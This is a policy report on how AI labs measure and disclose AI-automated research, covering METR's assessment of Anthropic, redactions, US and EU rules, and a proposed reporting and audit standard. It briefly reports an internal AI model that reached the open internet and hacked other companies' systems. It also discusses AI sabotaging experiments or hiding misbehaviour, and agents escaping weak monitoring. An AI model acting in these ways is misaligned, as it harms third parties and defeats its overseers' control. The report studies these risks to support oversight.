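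1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times.
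3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore arrives at about ten times.

Cotra calls her result very uncertain. Under Redwood Research's formula, which doesn't account for the third step, staff would need to work only about 5.3 times as fast for overall progress to double. A poll average of 12 is close to Cotra's figure and more than twice Redwood's, so it does little to help choose between them.

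METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. The acceleration METR measured therefore came mainly from AI helping people do research, and a rule that applied only after full automation would not have covered it.

### The redactions

Anthropic could redact non-public information without METR's agreement, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

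These gaps affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can partly assess the estimate of 1.9 because METR published the interval and the results under other assumptions. But METR published little of its reasoning for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, or of its analysis of what might slow progress down. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica also reports, but readers cannot tell whether it considered the right potential bottlenecks.

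Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with much of what METR concluded. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine, according to WGAU's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an updated version of Chan and Huamani's article. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up.

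The argument has some force, because faster progress at several labs could increase the danger that METR was assessing. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Publishing the missing evidence might not have ended the disagreement. METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. A second expert team with the same files might have arrived at 1.4 or 2.5, but the only way to find out is to give another team the files.

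METR's work with the labs doesn't always involve redactions on this scale. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. That study examined the risk that AI agents inside the labs would escape human control. Evidence about weak monitoring may embarrass a company, but it doesn't help a rival train a better model, as evidence about acceleration might. Regulators should therefore expect more secrecy about acceleration than about most other safety questions.

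Officials could read the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz accepts heavy redaction of the public text if there was no other way to get the assessment, and wants Congress to subpoena the redacted parts. Confidential access would let someone outside Anthropic and METR examine the reasoning without revealing it to competitors, though the officials would need staff who could understand it.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

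In the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra read the assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The table shows how the answers developed.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | AI had not yet doubled the speed of research |
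| August | Private version of the Risk Report | Just below two, but plausibly above it |
| Early November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the Risk Report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by mid-July |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it |

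Cotra's reading is reasonable, but it goes beyond METR's headline estimate in two ways. The policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer or a language model can grade. Models might be improving more slowly at vague, messy work. The policy also compares the present with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of that period, the correct baseline would be higher and the acceleration smaller. But if AI was already speeding up research by 2025, the correct baseline might be lower.

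The policy also lets Anthropic act on what it expects, not only on what it observes. A company that thinks it may "imminently" reach a doubling could decide that it already expects one, or say it is still unsure if it wants to wait. An outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had applied "expect" correctly unless the policy specified a probability and a period, such as a better than even chance within six months.

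Investors can sue a company over misleading statements in a filing like this, so the company has good reason to mention a risk early. That may explain why the wording is bolder than the August report's, although Anthropic also had nearly three more months of evidence by then. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to advertise rapid progress. Readers cannot tell from the filing which motive mattered most.

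Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed when METR published. McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis of its pace of progress. A useful report would name the baseline period, give an interval as well as a central estimate, and state what result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

### What can be learned from one lab

Anthropic invited METR in, but a lab that expected an embarrassing result might have refused. Other labs' figures could therefore be less accurate than Anthropic's, and there is no way to tell from this case. A single case is also not enough to estimate how often labs understate acceleration, and here the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's 1.97 came more from emphasis than from false numbers.

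Although this is only one case, it challenges the general claim that a careful lab's public report is enough to tell whether the lab has reached its own threshold. METR, which had the private version, found the public one misleading about the pace of progress. The case also shows that a very small outside team can produce an estimate in under three months. It provides no evidence that the estimate is right, because nobody has repeated it and the future rate of progress will not test it directly. Progress could slow next year even if METR was right about this year.

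Ideally, two teams would analyze the same records independently and compare answers only after both had finished. If one arrived at 1.8 and the other at 2.1, a regulator would learn that the evidence was too imprecise to show whether the threshold of two had been crossed. Judging by METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the gap could easily be wider.

### Terms for embedded assessors

McCandlish said that METR's assessment was separate from Anthropic's programme for embedded assessors and began well before it. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) sets out the programme's terms. Six METR staff would get access like an employee's, an arrangement Anthropic compared to examiners working inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights.

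OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

The limits on redaction are the most important difference between the October terms and those of METR's first assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't public. But a "narrow" redaction could remove a few words in each paragraph or the one chart that a conclusion depends on. If Anthropic alone decides what is narrow, the new terms could produce a report much like the last one. A better test would be whether a reader can still follow the reasoning for each main conclusion. Someone other than the lab should apply that test.

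OpenAI's agreed scopes make the work manageable, but they can also prevent an assessor from examining certain questions. Anthropic dropped the check on how it divided its computing power, which shows that a scope can shrink after work has started. METR disclosed the change, and regulators should probably require at least that.

Delays matter more as progress speeds up. If a lab's models improve at twice their old rate, a three-month delay leaves the public behind by what used to be six months of progress. A security flaw may justify waiting until the lab has fixed it, but a figure near a threshold is most useful to a regulator before the next model arrives. A lab could give the regulator the unredacted findings immediately and delay only the public version.

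Payment is the simplest term to compare where METR is the assessor, because METR accepts no compensation from the labs. But in both programmes, the lab chose its assessors. METR is now an assessor for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which should help it compare their figures using a common definition. However, a gap in its methods could affect the assessment of both labs.

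## What current laws and proposals require

None of the main AI safety rules in the United States or the European Union requires a lab to report how much of its research is done by AI. Some require labs to describe how they manage severe risks, and some call for audits, but a lab has to discuss automation only if it considers automation dangerous. In late 2026, members of Congress proposed stronger bills, one of which would let the government limit how fast models improve.

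### State laws and the EU code

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include the thresholds the developer has chosen for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A lab whose research had doubled in speed would therefore have to address the speedup only if it thought the speedup could lead to such harm.

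New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress point out that both laws cover models a lab uses only internally, but neither requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which one of its internal models reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

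SB 53 can give legal force to a threshold that a lab sets for itself, because a lab has to follow its published framework. Suppose a lab writes that it will stop using new models internally if its pace of improvement doubles. If it then measures a doubling and keeps using them, it breaks the law. But the lab chooses how to measure the pace, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab whose pace had reached 1.9 times the baseline could raise its threshold from two times to three. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which may be far less than stopping would cost the lab.

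Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint for federal law, treats the three state measures as a shared foundation. It proposes yearly audits of whether a developer has put its framework, internal controls and governance into practice. An auditor could confirm that a lab had measured automation as it committed to do in its framework, but could not object if the lab had made no such commitment.

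Two California bills cover those who assess and audit AI. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a statement of OpenAI's policy. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and to meet standards of independence and transparency. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such rules can matter a great deal, but neither bill would require labs to report automation figures for auditors to check.

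Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and report to the EU's AI Office. They define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and decide in advance how to respond to each. A lab could treat automated research as a path to loss of control and give it a tier, but the code sets no common figure for that tier, so two labs could set very different limits and both comply.

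### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

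In December, the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. A company that misses the date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

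The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the standards for controls are due. Each company also hires its own auditor, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The accord could still produce useful evidence if the auditors get good access, but its audits don't cover how much of a lab's research is done by AI.

The table sets out what each rule requires for automation figures.

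| Rule | Must a lab report a figure? | Does the rule define one? | Who checks? | Does a set value trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | No | Nobody outside the lab has to | Only if the lab puts one in its own framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | No | Nobody outside the lab has to | Only if the lab puts one in its own framework |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | No | Independent auditors, but of safety practices | Only if the lab sets one itself |
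| SB 813 (California bill) | No | No | Would designate qualified assessors | No |
| AB 1405 (California bill) | No | No | Would regulate AI auditors | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | Outside evaluators, in most cases, but of a model's risks | Only if the lab defines a tier for it |
| White House accord | No | No | Auditors the labs hire, but of model safety | No |

### The federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would go further. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

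Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Under the July 2026 version, a developer would publish a framework explaining how it reviews risk assessments before it uses a model internally. It would also send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of critical incident don't require actual harm. The commentary also describes a public register of the largest developers and a yearly government report on whether auditors remain independent of the industry.

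A lab could meet all these duties without reporting any automation figures. But the July bill would also give a new under secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The under secretary might be able to require every framework to state how the lab measures automation. Trahan's revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, but a reporting rule would not have to be a safety standard.

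Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to test models. The licence would do little about models that a lab keeps for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft by early December. It would place evaluators inside the labs to test models before release or internal use. The evaluators would work for the government, so a lab could not choose or pay them. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

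Hashim and colleagues also judge SAFE to be the first bill that directly addresses RSI and the pace of progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI, require labs to specify and stick to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of "meaningful human oversight". Together, these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

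SAFE could lead to mandatory figures even if it doesn't name one, because a bound on growth requires someone to measure growth. If CAISI specified the bound, every lab could face the same measure, but if each lab proposed its own, the result might resemble Anthropic's acceleration threshold, whose baseline only the company fully understands.

Bounds on inputs would be easier to check but might not limit how fast models improve. Suppose CAISI let each lab increase its computing power by 50% a year. It could check a lab's reports against its chip purchases and rental bills. But if AI helped the lab find better algorithms, its models could improve twice as fast without any extra chips, and the lab would stay within the limit.

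The bill's timing is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028. The Institute for Progress cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028.

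### Narrower bills and a disclosure proposal

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in June 2026, is one of the few bills to mention automated research as a reason to report. It would require a report when an internal model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

This trigger has no numerical threshold, so its effect depends on how people read the words. If an engineer asks an agent to make a training run faster and the agent halves the time, the lab would not have to report this on a narrow reading, because the engineer prompted the agent. In most automation at the labs so far, people set the goals in this way, so a lab where AI led a quarter of research tasks might have nothing to report. "Materially" is equally unclear, because a lab could argue that a 10% gain is too small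 to count and a regulator could disagree.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would instead have the government do the tracking. According to MeriTalk, Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan want CAISI to follow trends in how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. The bill would also widen what federal evaluators can request from participating developers. Such requests are weaker than a legal duty, because a lab might refuse or stop taking part. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

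Senators have also proposed that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The commission has long experience with false advertising, which would help if a lab exaggerated its automation to attract customers, but it has much less experience judging how fast AI models are improving.

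In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published the proposal closest to this subject, a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would fill the main gap in current law, but companies could respond with descriptions instead of figures. Three very different labs could all truthfully say, "Agents write most of our code under human supervision." To allow comparison, the rule would have to specify which figures companies must report.

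A few weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had sent Senate leaders a letter asking for mandatory, independent audits and binding, government-written safety standards. The table combines the letter with the October proposal.

| Proposal | Would a lab report a figure? | Who could define it? | Who would check? | Would a set value trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
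| FRONTIER | Not specifically, though it would summarise risks from internal use | The Commerce Department, perhaps, through its rules for frameworks | Licensed independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but with no automation threshold |
| MONITOR | Not specifically | No rule specific to automation | Independent organisations | Models would need a licence before release |
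| SAFE AI | Probably, if CAISI set a bound on growth | CAISI, or the labs under its supervision | Government evaluators inside the labs | Yes, if CAISI set a bound |
| ARI | It would disclose how it uses AI to develop models | The government would write safety standards | Independent auditors | The letter asks for binding standards but no automation threshold |

### Who should write the measure

OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the labs, academics, national security agencies and other countries to develop methods for measuring progress towards RSI. Labs would share their measurements with CAISI, and CAISI-certified outside assessors would periodically evaluate them. This position is the most specific of those here about measuring and checking.

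The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the plan depends on measures that don't exist yet and that the companies being measured would help write. As a precedent, it cites a law on reporting cyberattacks that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for rules on frameworks looks optimistic by comparison.

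The objection about timing is stronger than the one about the companies' involvement. Nobody outside the labs knows their logs well enough to write a workable definition alone. California's experience with self-driving cars also shows that a single definition written by a regulator can still produce figures that nobody can compare. Letting labs comment on a draft is less risky than giving them the final say.

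The strongest proposal comes from the coalition behind the letter, which wants Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set standards. In March 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, favoured independent verification of what labs do but thought it too early for the government to write safety standards. The two positions are closer on figures than on safety. A rule for counting AI-led tasks doesn't limit how many a lab may have, so someone who opposes government safety standards could still accept a government definition.

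The Institute for Progress proposes that CAISI write non-binding guidelines, with public input from labs and from evaluators such as METR. The guidelines would include thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research and the level of human oversight such research needs. The institute thinks their main value would be in getting government and industry to plan for a sudden jump in capabilities.

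OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, while the sponsors of SAFE want federal rules to be a floor that states can build on, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). OpenAI has a point about figures, because states could define them differently. If California counted merged lines of code and New York counted research tasks, a lab could report 90% to one and 10% to the other. Congress could avoid this by setting one national definition and letting states decide how to respond to a high figure.

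### Who should see the figures

The Institute for Progress wants labs to publish their figures voluntarily. It lists many kinds of useful information, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than people, how often people review each type of task, and how far a lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones. It also wants Congress to make labs report on risk management and incidents, to make them publish the documents that describe how their models should behave, and to protect whistleblowers.

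OpenAI's blueprint would make more of the reporting compulsory but less of it public. Labs would publish how they track progress towards RSI, with redactions for trade secrets, but the measurements and the assessors' findings would go to CAISI. A reader might therefore learn that a lab tracks the share of research tasks that AI leads, but not that the share is 26%.

Unlike the institute's plan, this would give the government a figure even if a lab no longer wanted to publish it, but outside experts could not check whether the government had understood it. Tomar's study of factory emissions also suggests that confidential reporting may do little to change companies' behavior.

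The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a temporary committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research. Congress could give such a committee the power to subpoena documents, and Mowshowitz wants it to use that power to get the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted. A subpoena doesn't depend on a lab's cooperation, and Congress could issue one long before a new regulator was ready. But it would produce only the records a lab already has, based on the lab's own definitions, so it suits a single investigation better than quarterly comparisons.

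Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects a whistleblower who reasonably believes that a lab's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A researcher who knew that a published automation figure was much too low might not qualify, because no law requires the figure and a wrong number may not be dangerous in itself. If reporting became mandatory, a false figure would break the law, and the researcher would have a much stronger claim to protection.

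### Whether a figure should bind

In its June blueprint, OpenAI opposed giving the government power to stop a release. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to go ahead. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under this plan, policymakers would learn of a high automation or capability figure, but the lab would not have to do anything in response.

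By September the company's position had changed somewhat. Lehane called for governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", and wrote that meeting them should come before capability growth. He did not explain who would decide that a lab had failed to meet one. If the lab decided, the bars would work much like today's company policies. Leaving the decision to CAISI would give it the kind of power the blueprint denied it.

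In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive goes further and proposes legislation with embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Enforcing such limits would require measuring speed, but METR's work at Anthropic produced estimates too uncertain to show clearly whether the company had passed its own limit.

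The Institute for Progress doesn't think current automation justifies applying the thresholds it proposes, and crossing one would not automatically lead to an order. The institute also warns against rules that put more cautious labs at a disadvantage, which a badly designed trigger could easily do. If one lab measures its automation thoroughly and reports 55%, while another counts carelessly and reports 45%, a 50% threshold applies only to the careful lab.

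Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone would have to measure AI systems' capabilities to decide which ones the ban covered. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar objection to proposals to pause recursive self-improvement (RSI). He asks whether a lab would be engaged in RSI if it used a coding agent to improve its training process, or if the agent ran the experiments and picked the best results. He isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition.

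Lorica's objection is much weaker against a duty to report. A lab could report separately how many experiments agents ran, how many they chose and how many went ahead without a person's approval, even if people disagreed about which of these amounted to RSI. Congress could therefore require the figures now and decide later whether to restrict labs based on any of them.

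## What a reporting standard and its verification would need

If Congress or another legislature required labs to report automation figures, someone would still have to write the rules for counting and find people able to repeat the count. In 2026 researchers published many of the components this would need, including a list of measures, a catalogue of research tasks and a scale for rating audits.

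### Choosing the measures

Chan and colleagues describe what each of their fourteen measures captures, how hard it is to collect, how it can mislead and how sensitive it is. The table covers eight that would be particularly useful to a regulator. Its last column draws on the paper's sensitivity ratings, but the paper leaves open exactly which figures should be public and which confidential.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | Who should see it |
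|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Whether staff are moving from doing research to instructing AI and checking its work | Time also shifts when priorities change, and software can't record thinking away from a screen | Public, in broad categories |
| Computing power by use | Whether a lab is using more of its chips to run its own AI agents | Labs may classify the same job differently, and efficient models need fewer chips | Regulator, with headline shares public |
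| Computing power's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to chips | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it | Regulator, with a rounded public figure |
| Compute efficiency | How much less computing power a lab needs for a given test score than a year earlier | The cause may not be AI | Public |
| AI's part in major decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations | Regulator |
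| Defects in AI-generated work | How often mistakes get past reviewers | It misses mistakes that nobody has found | Public for serious defects, with details for the regulator |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How often AI sabotages an experiment or hides misbehaviour | It misses attempts that stay hidden, and a misunderstood instruction can look like sabotage | Regulator |
| AI permissions | Which actions agents may take without human approval | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking | Public in outline, with details for the regulator |

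Some of these figures are hard to interpret alone. If a lab spends $600 million on computing power for research and $400 million on everything else, computing's share of the total is 60%. If the lab adds a $600 million training run the next year, the share rises to 75%, even if AI does no more of the work than before. A breakdown of computing power by use would show that the extra money went to training rather than to agents.

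Most of the measures also lag, because they record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that one task that still needs people can hold back all the others. If AI does 59 of 60 tasks and the whole process waits for the last one, automating that task raises AI's share only from 98% to 100% but might suddenly make research much faster.

Any such share depends on the list of tasks. Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to be useful here, as Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out. One is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything a lab does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, running experiments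 and services, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping chips working and keeping models available to customers. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times.

Epoch AI then rated AI's role in each task on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 means that AI "leads". Anthropic later used the same scale for its task index. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt.

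Even so, a regulator could use a common list to stop labs from choosing their own denominators. It would also have to decide how to weight the tasks. Suppose AI leads 30 of 60 tasks, but those 30 used to take up only 20% of researchers' time. AI's share is 50% if all tasks count equally and 20% if they count in proportion to the time they took. Labs should report both, because the first figure exaggerates the importance of small tasks and the second depends on old estimates of how long each task took. The regulator will also need to update the list, because some tasks may become unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of memos summarising results, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate in other ways.

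Figures on code and tasks don't fully capture who decides what to research. AISI discusses what evidence would help governments and the public track automation, and reports that AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects. It adds that as AI does a greater share of the work, each generation of AI shapes the next more. This is a good reason for any required set of figures to cover AI's part in major decisions, even though labs would find that harder to record than lines of code.

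### What the standard should fix

An auditor can't settle a dispute over an undefined term. Anthropic wrote that its staff's "productivity uplift" would have to be about ten times larger than it had observed to double the pace of overall progress. Redwood Research had to guess what "productivity uplift" meant. If it meant how much faster staff work, Redwood thought a fivefold uplift would be enough, not the roughly fortyfold uplift that Anthropic's statement implied. The two may have disagreed about how research works, or they may have been discussing different quantities.

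A definition should therefore give the numerator, the denominator and a rule for doubtful cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to slow AI development by limiting the computing power that labs use to make models more capable, so they need to define which uses count. They want a definition that works even if companies relabel their activities, and they want reasonable experts to largely agree on how to apply it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much than too little.

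A regulator could treat code of unknown authorship the same way. If AI wrote 700 of 1,000 changes, people wrote 200 and nobody knows who wrote the other 100, the lab would report 80% and disclose that the share might be as low as 70%. A lab that wanted a lower figure would then have to keep better records.

The reporting boundary should include every model that does research for the lab, including unreleased models and models the lab did not build. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could use other companies' public models for its research. It could also have its own public models do research that looks like ordinary customer traffic. A boundary that covered only internal systems would miss research done in either of these ways.

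Every lab should use the same calendar period as its baseline and keep its raw records from that period so it can recalculate the baseline if the definition changes.

Yearly reports would be too infrequent. Anthropic's task index rose steeply between February and August 2026, and a lab that reported only each February would not have disclosed such a rise until 2027. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that labs could disclose every two weeks how they use their computing power. That is realistic for figures a lab can calculate from its logs, but a quarterly schedule makes more sense for surveys and reviews of defects, which take staff time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, also calls for reviews after major changes such as new releases. For automation figures, a better time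 is when staff start using a new model internally, since the pace of research might change then.

Every lab should have to file the whole set of measures. If a lab can't supply a figure, the entry should stay in the report with an explanation, and only the regulator should be able to retire a measure. This requirement would be the main defence against selective reporting.

Compliance would also be expensive for smaller firms. If it cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.03% of a $10 billion research budget but 3% of a $100 million one. A regulator could let smaller labs start with the measures that Chan and colleagues consider easiest. For example, companies already track their research spending for budgets and taxes, while measuring defects requires them to label AI-generated work and trace faults back to it. But size alone is a poor test of who needs the full standard, because a small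 lab might build a very capable model. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. That would be a better cut-off, though someone would have to measure how far behind each system is.

Labs will find errors in their own figures, and a standard should not discourage corrections. For each restatement, the lab should give the old value, the new value and the reason, and should report errors separately from changes in definition. The regulator could require a restatement whenever an error moves a figure by more than, say, two percentage points.

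Finally, a named officer should sign the report. The officer needs authority to get records from every team, and their pay should not depend on the result. Dean and Larsen expect that if false disclosures carried real legal liability, chief executives and boards would check much more carefully that they weren't misleading anyone. The two accept that executives could still lie, or that staff could hide work from them.

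A more general objection is that any standard written now would soon be out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements. This caution makes more sense for formulas and tests than for record-keeping, because a lab can recalculate an old figure under a new definition only if it has kept the records. A regulator could therefore require record-keeping early and let the definitions of the measures expire after two years unless renewed.

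### A sample entry

The entry below shows how these rules might work for one measure. The lab, the dates and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of merged code changes made without human edits, definition 1.2 |
| Period | January to March 2027 |
| Numerator | Merged changes that AI wrote and no person altered. Instructions, comments and approvals do not count as edits, and neither do changes to spacing. |
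| Denominator | All changes merged into code used for AI research, except automatic updates by non-AI software |
| Value | 65% (33,800 of 52,000) |
| Doubtful cases | The 33,800 include 2,600 changes of unknown authorship. Without them, the numerator is 31,200 and the value is 60%. |
| Same measure by lines of code | 78% |
| Boundary | The whole corporate group and its contractors, with 96% of research staff and 98% of research computing power. The figure leaves out a team of 40 that joined in March. |
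| Models | Three released models, two unreleased models and one model from another company |
| Baseline | 21% in January to March 2026, on the same definition |
| Previous quarter | 58%, restated from 55% because the lab's software had missed one agent's changes |
| Human review | Of the 31,200 changes known to have no human edits, people approved 90% and opened every altered file in 50%. |
| Known limits | The figure doesn't measure how useful the code is, and it rises if agents split their work into smaller changes. |
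| Records | Code repository, agent logs and staff accounts |
| Check | An assessor recounted the total and traced 400 random changes of known authorship. The lab had recorded human edits that nobody made in 8 of them and missed real edits in 4, so the value is probably about 1 percentage point too low. |
| Back-check | A second assessor repeated 80 of the 400 and disagreed about one. |
| Assurance | Reasonable assurance, at AI Assurance Level 2 of 4. The opinion lapses if the lab changes the software that identifies authors. |
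| Frequency | Quarterly, within 30 days, and again when staff start using a new model |
| Who sees it | The public sees everything except the names of unreleased models and the breakdown by team. |
| Responsible officer | A. Example, head of research infrastructure |

A lab could still lower this figure by telling staff to rename one variable in every AI-written change. The assessor would probably notice a sudden increase in one-word edits, and the regulator could then tighten the definition. The same trick could lower the share by lines, so the regulator would also need a measure that doesn't depend on edits, such as how researchers spend their time.

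### Checking the figures

An assessor can check much of this entry by recounting. They should start from the raw repository, not the lab's summary, and trace a random sample of changes to the people or agent sessions that produced them. This would be easier if all labs labelled AI-generated code the same way. Chan and colleagues mention a labelling standard from Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

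Computing logs are more useful for research that produces little code. Dean and Larsen want labs to record the chips, time, code and data each research job uses, who owns the job, and which agent, if any, started it. An assessor could use the last field to calculate how much computing power went to experiments that agents started.

Labs would then sort the jobs by purpose. Dean and Larsen want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects that the lab has classified as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. If a lab had misclassified 10% of that computing power, 30 independent draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If it had misclassified only 2%, the chance would be 45%. Random sampling is much better at exposing a widespread practice than at exposing a single secret project.

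Lifland says the assessor has to confirm both that the computing power in the records went where the lab claims and that the lab isn't using more elsewhere. For the second check, the assessor could compare the logs with the number of chips the lab owns or rents. A lab with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its logs account for 30.2 million and 7% of the chips' time was idle, about a million chip-hours are missing, enough to keep 3,100 chips running the whole time. The assessor can then ask the lab about the gap, for which it may have a good explanation.

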